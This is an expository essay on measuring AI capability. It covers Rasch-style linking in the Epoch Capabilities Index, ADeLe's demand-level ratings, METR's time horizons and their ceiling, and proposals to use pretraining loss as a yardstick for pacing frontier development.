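Even the equal spacing depends, as in conjoint measurement, on whether ability and difficulty are combined by adding or multiplying. If A = e^θ and B = e^b, the Rasch formula becomes P = A / (A + B). This makes exactly the same predictions, but abilities that are evenly spaced in θ are not evenly spaced in A.

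Estimates also depend on which items and models are in the table. If the Rasch model were exactly true, any fair selection of items would give the same difference in ability between two models, apart from chance. For real benchmarks it is only approximately true, so adding geometry items will raise the estimated ability of models that are good at geometry, and adding models that are unusually bad at geometry will make those items look harder.

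### Linking benchmarks into one index

AI developers need a way to compare models that took different tests, because individual benchmarks quickly stop being useful. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) collected 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used for their models. Models from at least one of the three companies had already reached 80% on 27 of them. All but two of the other 25 dated from 2024 or 2025. Companies tended to drop a benchmark once their models did very well on it, as happened with MMLU. Because of this benchmark saturation, a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have few informative tests in common.

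The Epoch Capabilities Index links benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them, much as Wedgwood used silver to connect his clay scale to the mercury thermometer. Suppose a model scores 73% on an old benchmark and 27% on a new one. If we treat each benchmark as a single Rasch item, the model's ability is one unit above the old benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the new one's, so the new benchmark is two units harder. Now suppose a later model is tested only on the new benchmark and scores 73%. Its ability is one unit above the new benchmark's difficulty and therefore three above the old one's, although it was never tested on the old one. The scale can thus extend far beyond the old benchmark's ceiling.

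This assumes that both benchmarks track the same thing. Suppose the old benchmark is about maths, the new one is about coding, and the linking model is unusually bad at coding for its level. It might then score 12% instead of 27% on the new benchmark. The new benchmark would look three units harder than the old one, and the later model would gain one unit without answering any more questions correctly. Using many linking models reduces such errors if they are random, but it doesn't help if a whole generation of models was better at maths than at coding.

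The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index started with nearly 40 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When α is 1, this is equivalent to the Rasch formula. The slope α allows some benchmarks to separate models more sharply than others. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. When a model's index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

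Epoch AI fixes the zero and unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These are some of the values in Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, which predate GPT-6 Astra:

| Model | Released | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | none (anchor) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | none (anchor) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
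| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |

The intervals of the top four overlap almost completely, so the index gives little reason to rank one above another, but it clearly separates all four from GPT-5.

The values also move when Epoch AI adds data. In Epoch AI's data up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had 154.0 and GPT-5.2 had 152.0. In the September data, Gemini 3 Pro has 153.1 and GPT-5.2 has 153.3, so their order has reversed. Both changes are within the stated uncertainty. Epoch AI warns that a model's value may shift even if its own scores haven't changed, because the analysis fits all the models and benchmarks together.

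Epoch AI also points out that the index has no maximum. This is true of the formula, but the finite set of benchmarks imposes a practical limit. The analysis records scores above 99.9% as 99.9% to avoid perfect scores, and it excludes any model without at least four scores between 10% and 90%. A model that solved every task would therefore get no index value until someone added harder benchmarks.

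### Whether ten points are always the same amount

The index is supposed to have equal units. Epoch AI says that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. The formula guarantees only that, on any one benchmark, ten points always multiply the odds of success by the same factor. For ARC-AGI, that factor is about eight, so rises from 10% to 48%, from 50% to 89%, and from 90% to 98.7% each count as ten points.

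Those gains may not be equally impressive or useful. A company that needs an AI to keep accounts without errors may care most about the last few percent, while a researcher looking for a new proof may care most about whether it succeeds at all. The formula also requires every benchmark to follow a curve of the same basic shape. If scores on some benchmarks rise quickly at first and then slowly, the fitted distances between models will be wrong, even if their order is right.

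Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity. It gives the example of a model with a maths index of 160 and a general index of 155, which does as well on maths as a typical model at 160 but worse elsewhere. Epoch AI is sensible to publish these indices, and by doing so it concedes that one number leaves something out. The general index works best as a summary of models with similar strengths, and a highly specialised model can get a low value even if it excels at its speciality.

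### Has progress accelerated?

Equal units matter most for claims that AI progress has sped up. The best-known claim uses the index itself. Epoch AI took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, selected the 17 that had the highest index when they came out, and fitted two straight lines that join at a breakpoint. The best breakpoint was 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. Epoch AI calls this a 90% acceleration, though the fitted slopes give 85%.

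With only seventeen data points, the estimates are imprecise. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the breakpoint is March 2023 to August 2024. The bent line still fit better than a single straight line in most resampled versions of the data, even after a penalty for its extra complexity, so some acceleration on this scale is likely.

The cause is less clear. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But the first of these, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, after that interval ended.

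Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the idea more carefully by comparing how well eight kinds of curve predicted later results. It used four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- an index of maths benchmarks;
- an index built from WeirdML;
- the time horizon calculated by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time.

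All except the WeirdML index showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fit those three best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a jump between them and growth two to three times as fast for reasoning models. Several smooth curves fit nearly as well, so the data don't establish a sudden break. In Epoch AI's update with the September data, the record score rose by 14 points a year among reasoning models and 6 among the others.

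The acceleration depends on the index's units. If every point above 128, roughly the record in April 2024, counted as half a point, the models would stay in the same order. But growth would be 8.3 points a year before the breakpoint and about 7.7 after it, so there would be no acceleration. Epoch AI's formula doesn't allow this rescaling, but that supports the acceleration only if the formula is right about both the older and the newer benchmarks.

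The time horizon illustrates the same problem. Epoch AI reports that, when it launched the index, five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that relationship held, steady growth in the index would mean exponential growth in hours. Someone who thinks capability is proportional to hours would then conclude that capability was accelerating, even though the index rose in a straight line. Epoch AI therefore used the logarithm of the time horizon, which rises in a straight line when the horizon doubles at a steady rate, and still found a speed-up.

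The same speed-up on a single benchmark covering both periods would be more convincing, because it would need no linking. WeirdML is the closest example in the report, and a single straight line fitted its scores best. This isn't strong evidence against acceleration, since WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML differs because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their training on such conditions. The three measures that did accelerate mainly cover maths and programming, where computers can check answers and developers can train models on the results. So the speed-up may be real but limited to those areas.

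### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic uses its own version of the index. According to notes published under the title *Epoch AI*, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's values aren't comparable with Epoch AI's.

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reported that the model was well above the company's earlier trend. The estimated increase in growth depends on where the new trend starts. With a breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. With a breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.6, which came out ten weeks later, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. The later breakpoint leaves only two months of progress for estimating the new rate, so one unusually good model can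 make the estimate very high. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend.

Measured progress also depends on which benchmarks an index includes. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that outside estimates on Epoch AI's index put Mythos Preview roughly on the existing trend, while Anthropic's version shows about six months of progress in two. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic includes more coding and other tasks that require a model to act on its own, whereas maths has more influence at the top of Epoch AI's index. If so, both results can be correct, because Mythos Preview could have been a large step forward in coding and an ordinary one in maths. In that case, no single figure for its general progress would be correct for every purpose.

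The choice of models has a similar effect. In November 2026, METR used Anthropic's index to assess how much research at the company had sped up. According to Globaia, METR's figure was higher than the one Anthropic had published with Claude Haiku 5.5, mainly because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

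## Experiments that grade tasks before testing models

For its index, Epoch AI estimates how hard a benchmark is from how badly models do on it. An experimenter can instead grade the tasks before any model attempts them, then measure how the success rate falls as the tasks demand more. One such grade, the demand level, records how much of an ability a task requires and stays fixed after the results come in.

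The eight crude indicators in the cup-of-tea example had no such grades. Voudouris and colleagues got 62.5% by counting how many of them responded to the heat. Suppose the chocolate is known to melt at 34°C, and one of the liquids is known to pass its mark only at 60°C. If the chocolate melts and the liquid stays below its mark, the tea is between 34°C and 60°C. Adding ten indicators that respond to anything lukewarm would raise the score from 62.5% to 83%, but the measured range would still be 34°C to 60°C.

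### A capability as a curve

Voudouris and colleagues define a capability by how the chance of success changes with the demands of the task. In their notation, an evaluator estimates

p(v | π, θ)

where v is a behaviour such as giving the right answer, π stands for the features of the task, and θ for the properties of the system that affect the result. The evaluator keeps the system fixed and varies π. Nobody needs to know how the model works inside, just as people can find the force that breaks a glass without knowing any chemistry.

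Here are some invented success rates for two models on maths problems with different numbers of steps:

| | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 100% | 95% | 50% | 5% | 62.5% |
| Model F | 70% | 65% | 60% | 55% | 62.5% |

Both models score 62.5% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each kind of problem. On 16-step problems, F beats E by 55% to 5%, while E does much better on two-step problems. E's results support the claim that it can solve problems of up to about eight steps. F's success rate hardly falls as steps are added, so the number of steps can't be the main reason F fails, and perhaps it often misreads the question.

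Voudouris and colleagues recommend four steps for measuring a capability:

1. Decide exactly which system to test. A bare model and the same model with safety filters and a search tool are different systems. A glass in a padded box is still fragile, but the box and glass together are less so.
2. Propose which features of a task make it harder for the system.
3. Find a way to put numbers on those features, before testing and without looking at the system's results.
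4. Vary the features, run the system many times at each setting, and map how the chance of success changes.

Voudouris and colleagues use arithmetic as an example. They propose that success depends on the number of steps, the number of digits, and how complicated the carrying is. The evaluator would set problems with many combinations of these and estimate the model's chance of answering each correctly. The capability is then the whole pattern of these chances, though a summary such as the largest number of steps at which the model still usually succeeds may be enough. They expect that a model might fail suddenly beyond some number of steps, decline gradually as numbers get longer, or do badly only when two demands are high together, but they report no results from running the experiment.

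Arithmetic suits this method unusually well because a computer can generate sums of any length and check the answers, so there are always harder problems to test. It is much less clear what to count when the task is to give legal advice or find a flaw in a proof. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a mature theory of what makes problems hard for language models, and they see building one as the main work ahead.

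### The objection to estimates based only on scores

Item response theory also produces curves of success against difficulty, but most AI researchers who use it estimate the difficulty from the results. Voudouris and colleagues call this circular, because it defines a hard item as one that systems fail and an able system as one that passes items others fail. Two items can get the same difficulty estimate for unrelated reasons, and the estimates don't show how to write a new item of a chosen difficulty. They also object that a model's estimated ability can change when analysts add other models to the data, as happens with Epoch AI's index.

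A defender can answer much of this. Estimates of any quantity change with new data, but that doesn't mean the quantity itself depends on the data. If the formula fits, the changes should be small and shrink as results accumulate. Analysts can also hold the item difficulties constant once they have good estimates of them, and then score each new model on its own.

The defender can also point out that grades assigned in advance may be wrong, and that only results can reveal the errors. People might rate a problem as demanding because it is long, when its length does not make it harder for models, as with Model F. The linear logistic test model, which psychologists have had since 1973, combines the two approaches. It treats an item's difficulty as a weighted sum of its rated demands, and analysts estimate the weights from results. Voudouris and colleagues accept that such methods can predict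 the difficulty of new items, so their objection is strongest against an ability score that comes with no account of what makes the items hard. Such a score may still rank models well, but it gives little guidance about tasks unlike those in the table.

### Rating 16,108 questions

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", is an attempt to grade tasks for general abilities. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated each of 16,108 questions, drawn from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, on 18 scales. *Nature* published the study in April 2026.

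Eleven of the scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds. Five cover knowledge, including the natural sciences and everyday facts. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it, which Zhou and colleagues call its volume. They added a nineteenth number for how hard the answer is to guess, because a multiple-choice question is easier than the same question without options.

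Each scale runs from 0 to "5+", and the levels are supposed to reflect how rare it is for people to succeed. At level 3, a random group of 1,000 people should have a 95% chance of including at least one who answers correctly. At level 4, it should take a group of 10,000. This works out at about 3 people in 1,000 for level 3 and 3 in 10,000 for level 4. (If each of 1,000 people has a 0.3% chance, the chance that they all fail is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.)

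Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each question rather than testing thousands of people on it. They wrote a rubric for each scale, with a description of every level and three example questions, and GPT-4o used the rubrics to produce 289,944 ratings. Five of the researchers also rated a sample of 900 cases, with three of them rating each case. Their agreement with one another averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 counts as good, and GPT-4o's agreement with the ratings they settled on after discussion averaged 0.86.

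So the rubrics are clear enough for people and a model to apply them in much the same way. But a level-4 question may not be too hard for nearly everyone. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the Sally–Anne test may be level 4 for understanding other minds. In this test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. By the population rule, only about 3 people in 10,000 could answer this question, but most five-year-olds can.

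The ratings are useful even before anyone tests a model. For example, they show that a civil service exam described as a test of logical reasoning also depends heavily on several other abilities. They also help explain why researchers disagree about whether AI models can reason. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on a more demanding one. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) concludes that both sides of the disagreement are partly right.

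### Reading an ability off the curve

Zhou and colleagues ran 15 language models on the questions, the strongest being OpenAI's o1. Hardly any questions test natural science alone, for example, so they used each question only for the scales on which it had its highest rating. For each scale, they plotted a model's success rate at each level, fitted an S-shaped curve, and took the model's ability to be roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time.

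For Llama-3.1-405B, about 3,800 questions qualified for the natural science scale. The model got 62% of them right, and its curve crossed 50% at level 4.3. If someone repeated the 699 hardest questions 500 times, the overall score would drop below 40%, but the success rate at each level would stay the same, so the ability estimate would stay at 4.3. This is an advantage over a benchmark average. The estimate also uses only the model's own results, so adding other models to the study doesn't change it.

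The choice of questions still affects the curves somewhat. A question rated 4 for science and 4 for logic counts towards both curves, so a model that is weak at logic will look weaker at science too. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that this makes the curves depend on how the demands are combined in the chosen questions.

The estimates are least reliable for the best models. Some have abilities above 5, although the ratings stop at "5+". If a model gets 90% at level 4 and 80% at level 5, an S-shaped curve through those two points reaches 50% at about level 6.7. But nobody has tested the model at level 6, and it might fail every task there. To keep the curves from extending indefinitely, Zhou and colleagues assumed that every model scores zero at an imaginary level 20, and gave this assumption as much weight as all the real results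 together. The assumption is reasonable, but it strongly affects the estimated ability of a model that rarely fails.

### Predicting success on new questions

Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. For each model, they trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on the nineteen numbers for each question. They compared it with a random forest that used a numerical summary of the question's words, and with a Llama model trained to predict the same thing from the question's text.

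The table gives the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen success as more likely than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5, as would giving every question the model's average score. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the better ones.

| What the predictor had not seen | Demand ratings | Word summary | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
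| Any question from that task | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Any question from that benchmark | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

The ratings predicted no better than the trained Llama on familiar kinds of question, but they predicted better on unfamiliar ones. Their probabilities were also more accurate. On new benchmarks, the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates was about 4 percentage points, compared with 11 and 12 for the other two methods. Once the ratings existed, training took four seconds per model, compared with 300 hours for the Llama.

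Microsoft describes the result as about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o, which seems to be a misreading. The preprint's 0.88 for GPT-4o is a score of the kind in the table, not a percentage of correct predictions, and it applies to new questions from familiar tasks. The score for GPT-4o was 0.85 on new tasks and 0.83 on new benchmarks. The score for o1 on new benchmarks was 0.71, so the method worked less well for the strongest model in the study.

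Good predictions are evidence that the ratings capture something that affects the models' performance, but weaker evidence that they measure 18 separate abilities, because a predictor given only the six most useful ratings did nearly as well. According to the supplement, even a predictor given only how unusual, long and guessable a question was did fairly well, though none of these is an ability in the ordinary sense.

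The predictions also provide no evidence that the levels are evenly spaced. A decision tree uses only whether a rating is above or below some cut-off. If Zhou and colleagues had labelled the levels 0, 1, 10, 11, 50 and 1,000 instead of 0 to 5, the random forest would have made the same predictions.

### Whether the levels are equal steps

Zhou and colleagues nevertheless designed the levels as a ratio scale, on which a level-6 question demands twice as much as a level-3 question. They suggest that doubling the level should halve the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures). The S-shaped curves in the same study don't follow this rule, because their log-odds fall by the same amount with each additional level. For example, a model might have log-odds of 2 at level 2 (an 88% success rate) and 0 at level 4 (50%), whereas halving the log-odds would give 1 at level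 4.

The population rule offers a better case for equal steps. If each level makes success ten times rarer among people, the steps are equal in that sense, much as each step on the Richter scale multiplies the size of the shaking by ten. Researchers can at least check this claim, and *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* tried to, with questions from school tests, reasoning tests and a large British health study, for which human success rates are available. It rated the questions with ADeLe's rubrics and used language models to estimate what share of the world's population would answer each one correctly.

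A factor of ten per level did not fit all the scales. Success became about 32 times rarer with each level of volume, 17 times rarer with each level of attention, and 5 times rarer with each level of knowledge. For comprehension, the factor was about 1, so questions with higher ratings were hardly any harder for people. Going up three levels makes success about 33,000 times rarer on the volume scale but only about 130 times rarer on the knowledge scale. An ability of 4 on one scale is therefore not comparable to an ability of 4 on the other, and a chart that draws the two as equal spokes is misleading.

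These factors are rough. On one set of reasoning tests, the language models could predict a whole sample's results from a subgroup's to within 3 or 4 percentage points. On TIMSS, an international maths and science test for schoolchildren, the typical error was 12 to 16 points, and the estimates correlated with the true results at only 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted success rates correlated with the full results at about 0.83, so on that measure the language models' estimates were worse than no adjustment. Nobody can check the estimates for the whole world. The analysis also fitted a straight line through the levels on each scale, which gives an average step size but doesn't show that the steps are equal.

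Even a perfectly recalibrated scale would still be tied to the human population. A question that only one of the roughly 8 billion people alive could answer would be a little above level 10. The rule gives no level to questions that nobody can answer, so it can't rank them by difficulty. Zhou and colleagues plan a second set of rubrics from 5 to "10+", which would help with the shortage of hard questions but wouldn't extend the scale much beyond level 10.

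Counting steps or digits avoids this limit, since there is always a longer sum. Zhou and colleagues considered building scales that way but rejected the idea because a step of reasoning and a fact of chemistry have no common unit. Evaluators seem to have to choose between narrow scales with no upper end and broad scales that people have to anchor.

### METR's time horizon

METR grades every task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR first timed people with relevant expertise and then gave the same tasks to AI models. Most of the tasks involve software. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the examples of training a classifier, which takes a person about 45 minutes, and training an image model that resists deliberate attempts to fool it, which takes about four hours. According to Epoch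 AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran each model about eight times on each task.

METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the results, using the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The model itself may finish much faster than a person.

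Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the first and 1 to 4 on the second, so making the task 16 times longer has divided the odds by 16. This means that β is 1. To bring the odds down from 4 to 1 to even, the task has to be four times longer than an hour, so the time horizon is four hours. The formula then gives these chances:

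| Time a person needs | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours | 64 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's chance of success | 94% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 6% |

The choice of 50% can affect which model ranks higher. Suppose a second model has a horizon of six hours but a flatter curve, with β at 0.5. It reaches 80% only on tasks of about 22 minutes or less, compared with an hour for the first model. The second model is better at tasks longer than 2 hours and 40 minutes, but the first is better at shorter ones, so someone who needs reliable help with small jobs should prefer the first model despite its shorter time horizon.

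Real results can also depart from a smooth curve. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A comment under *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* notes that the model completed about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours but about half of those lasting four to 16 hours. With so few long tasks, this may be chance, but the time a task takes people is clearly not the only thing that makes it hard for a model. The comment also suggests that failures on tasks shorter than a minute may have lowered the model's 80% horizon. Such failures change the whole curve, including the part that describes much longer tasks.

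### The ceiling at 16 hours

The horizons have grown quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude Opus 3 at about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 at an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours a year after that. METR has struggled to supply enough long tasks to keep up. The interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to more than 20, and METR thought the upper end was unrealistic and attributed it to this shortage. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

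In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR described this as "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks." Anthropic reports that horizons have been doubling about every four months, and at that rate the interval spans nearly 11 months of progress. In December 2026, METR wrote in a headline on its home page that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

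The ceiling arises because, if a model completes more than half of even the longest tasks, the task length at its 50% point is longer than any of the tasks, and its position depends on the shape of the curve. ADeLe has the same problem with abilities above 5.

Some people have tried to get past the ceiling by converting other scores into hours. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) compared capability scores with time horizons for 14 reasoning models, found a very close fit, and predicted about 16 hours for Mythos Preview before METR published its result. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* started from Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours, converted the jump in a capability index into 2.86 doublings, and got 87 hours. Both calculations are sensible, but their results differ by a factor of more than five. METR's interval includes the first figure and excludes the second,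 but METR was at the limit of what its tasks could measure, so the interval doesn't settle which estimate is more accurate.

Extrapolation sometimes works. Voudouris and colleagues point out that engineers estimate how much load a material can bear without breaking every sample. The researchers hope that evaluators can similarly use harmless tasks to estimate how well a model would do at dangerous ones. Engineers can extrapolate because they know a lot about how materials behave under stress, including when the usual rules stop applying. But nobody knows whether a model that handles two-day tasks will decline gradually on two-week tasks or lose track of the project on the fourth day.

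### Hours of work and amounts of capability

Working time is a ratio scale. It has a true zero, and durations add, so a three-hour task followed by a five-hour task takes about eight hours. It is therefore meaningful to say that the time horizon of Opus 4.6 is eight times that of Sonnet 3.7.

It doesn't follow that Opus 4.6 is eight times as capable. The height of a high-jump bar is also on a ratio scale. Many teenagers can clear 1.2 metres and only a handful of people have ever cleared 2.4 metres, but nobody would say that the champions are twice as good at jumping. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that all existing measures of AI capability have this problem, although they may put models in roughly the right order.

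In one case, though, doubling the horizon would mean halving the rate of mistakes, which is a real ratio between models. Suppose a long task is a string of equally hard short steps, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. A model with a four-hour horizon then has about a 16% chance of making a mistake in any given hour, and a model with an eight-hour horizon has about an 8% chance. This assumption is testable because it implies that the four-hour model succeeds on only 6% of 16-hour tasks, whereas the curve in the worked example gives 20%.

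A comment under *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* makes a similar point as a criticism, calling a 16-hour task basically two eight-hour tasks "stapled together". Zhou and colleagues would partly agree. In their example, a question with ten simple additions is harder to get completely right than a question with one, but it needs no more skill with numbers. ADeLe measures the extra time as volume, separately from abilities, so METR's unit is close to just one of ADeLe's 18 scales.

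This goes too far for some tasks. A person may spend two days on a bug because there is a lot of work to do, or because the right idea takes that long to find. Working more carefully would help with the first kind of task but not necessarily with the second. METR's horizon combines the two, so a model could double its horizon by improving at either. That may not matter to an employer deciding how much work to hand over, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether models are getting better at having ideas.

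The human times also depend on who does the timing runs, since an expert may finish in an hour what takes a newcomer a day. This problem is worse for longer tasks, because fewer people can complete them. Longer tasks also take more work to time. If METR had three people attempt each of 30 month-long tasks, it would need seven and a half years of skilled work. A task that no person can finish has no human time, so METR would need another way to grade it.

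## Two yardsticks for one quantity: text prediction and capability indices

Benchmarks, indices and time horizons all start from tasks that a model passes or fails. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed judging models by how well they predict text instead. He wanted AI companies to agree not to go past a certain score until they can monitor their models better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December that the score misses much of what makes models capable. Both published figures that AI companies normally keep secret. If general capability is a single quantity, text prediction and task-based measures should at least roughly agree, and these figures make it possible to check whether they do.

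### How log-perplexity works

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text, which produces a base model. In reinforcement learning, the main later stage, developers reward outputs that score well, such as correct solutions to science problems. Log-perplexity, also known as loss, describes only the base model.

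Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Testers give the model a text and look up the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. They take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. Suppose a text begins "It was raining, so we" and continues with these four tokens:

| Next token | Probability the model gave it | Negative logarithm |
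|---|---|---|
| stayed | 25% | 1.39 |
| at | 50% | 0.69 |
| home | 80% | 0.22 |
| reading | 10% | 2.30 |

The average, 1.15, is the log-perplexity. The perplexity is e^1.15, or about 3.2, so the model's predictions were on average about as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token correctly with certainty would have a log-perplexity of 0.

Now suppose a second model gives "reading" a probability of 12% and is otherwise the same. Neither model would have guessed the word, so a pass/fail test would probably score them equally, but the second model's loss is lower, at 1.11. Loss varies continuously with the model's probabilities, so it can register very small improvements.

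Loss also adds up in much the same way as length. The probability a model gives to a text is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn, so the log probabilities of the tokens add up to the log probability of the text. Joining two maths problems gave a similar sum only if success on one didn't affect success on the other, but the sum for loss is exact without that assumption. Loss is on a ratio scale too, but halving a model's loss doesn't mean doubling its capability, and neither does doubling its time horizon.

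The lowest possible loss is also above zero, because every real text contains some unpredictability. If a programmer has named a variable after the family dog, for example, even a perfect predictor can only guess at the name. Nobody knows how far above zero the floor is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list this unknown floor among four weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges. A given improvement is more impressive when the floor is higher. A model that lowers the loss on some text from 0.99 to 0.76 has removed 59% of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.6, but only 29% if it is 0.2.

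Loss still depends on a finite list of tasks. A text of a million tokens is a list of a million small prediction tasks, each scored on a very fine scale, and a different text would give a different loss.

### OpenAI's figures

Pachocki argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from the single, simple process of training a predictor on a very large body of text. He also describes the predictor as a compressor, because the better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to store the text. A token that the model assigns a probability of one half takes one bit, and one assigned a probability of one quarter takes two.

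Predicting text might require intelligence. The next line of a program is easier to predict for someone who understands what the program is for, and the next line of a proof is easier for someone who can do the mathematics. If new abilities mostly come from better prediction, loss should reflect all of them, including any that nobody has thought to test, whereas no benchmark is guaranteed to do so.

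According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked this score since at least 2019. For GPT-3.5 and later models, it measured loss on internal code that it kept out of training. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November 2026. Between GPT-3.5 and the unreleased model, the geometric mean probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 48%.

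Most of that improvement came in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two joined lines to the released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The factor could be from four to ten, depending on how the lines are fitted.

Some of the pattern could come from the measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI admits it has only a little held-out data, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible. Newer models may also train on more code, which would help them predict code in particular.

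Pachocki says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. At the rate of improvement since February, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months. But the loss alone reveals little about what a model can do. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a comment Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. People learned what the model at 0.76 could do by giving it mathematics problems.

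### Anthropic's figures, and why 0.237 may not beat 0.761

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the Chinese outlet 机器之心 reports losses of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, and 0.225 for an internal model from November 2026.

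The losses of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are calculated with different code and in different units, because each company uses its own. Only the shapes of the two loss curves can therefore be compared (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Astra's loss of 0.761 is more than three times Fable's, but this doesn't show that Fable predicts better.

One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the word "umbrella" a probability of 25%. The first treats it as a single token, with a loss of 1.39. The second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 50%, so its average loss per token is 0.69. The models predict the word equally well, but the second has half the loss per token. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word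 than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token.

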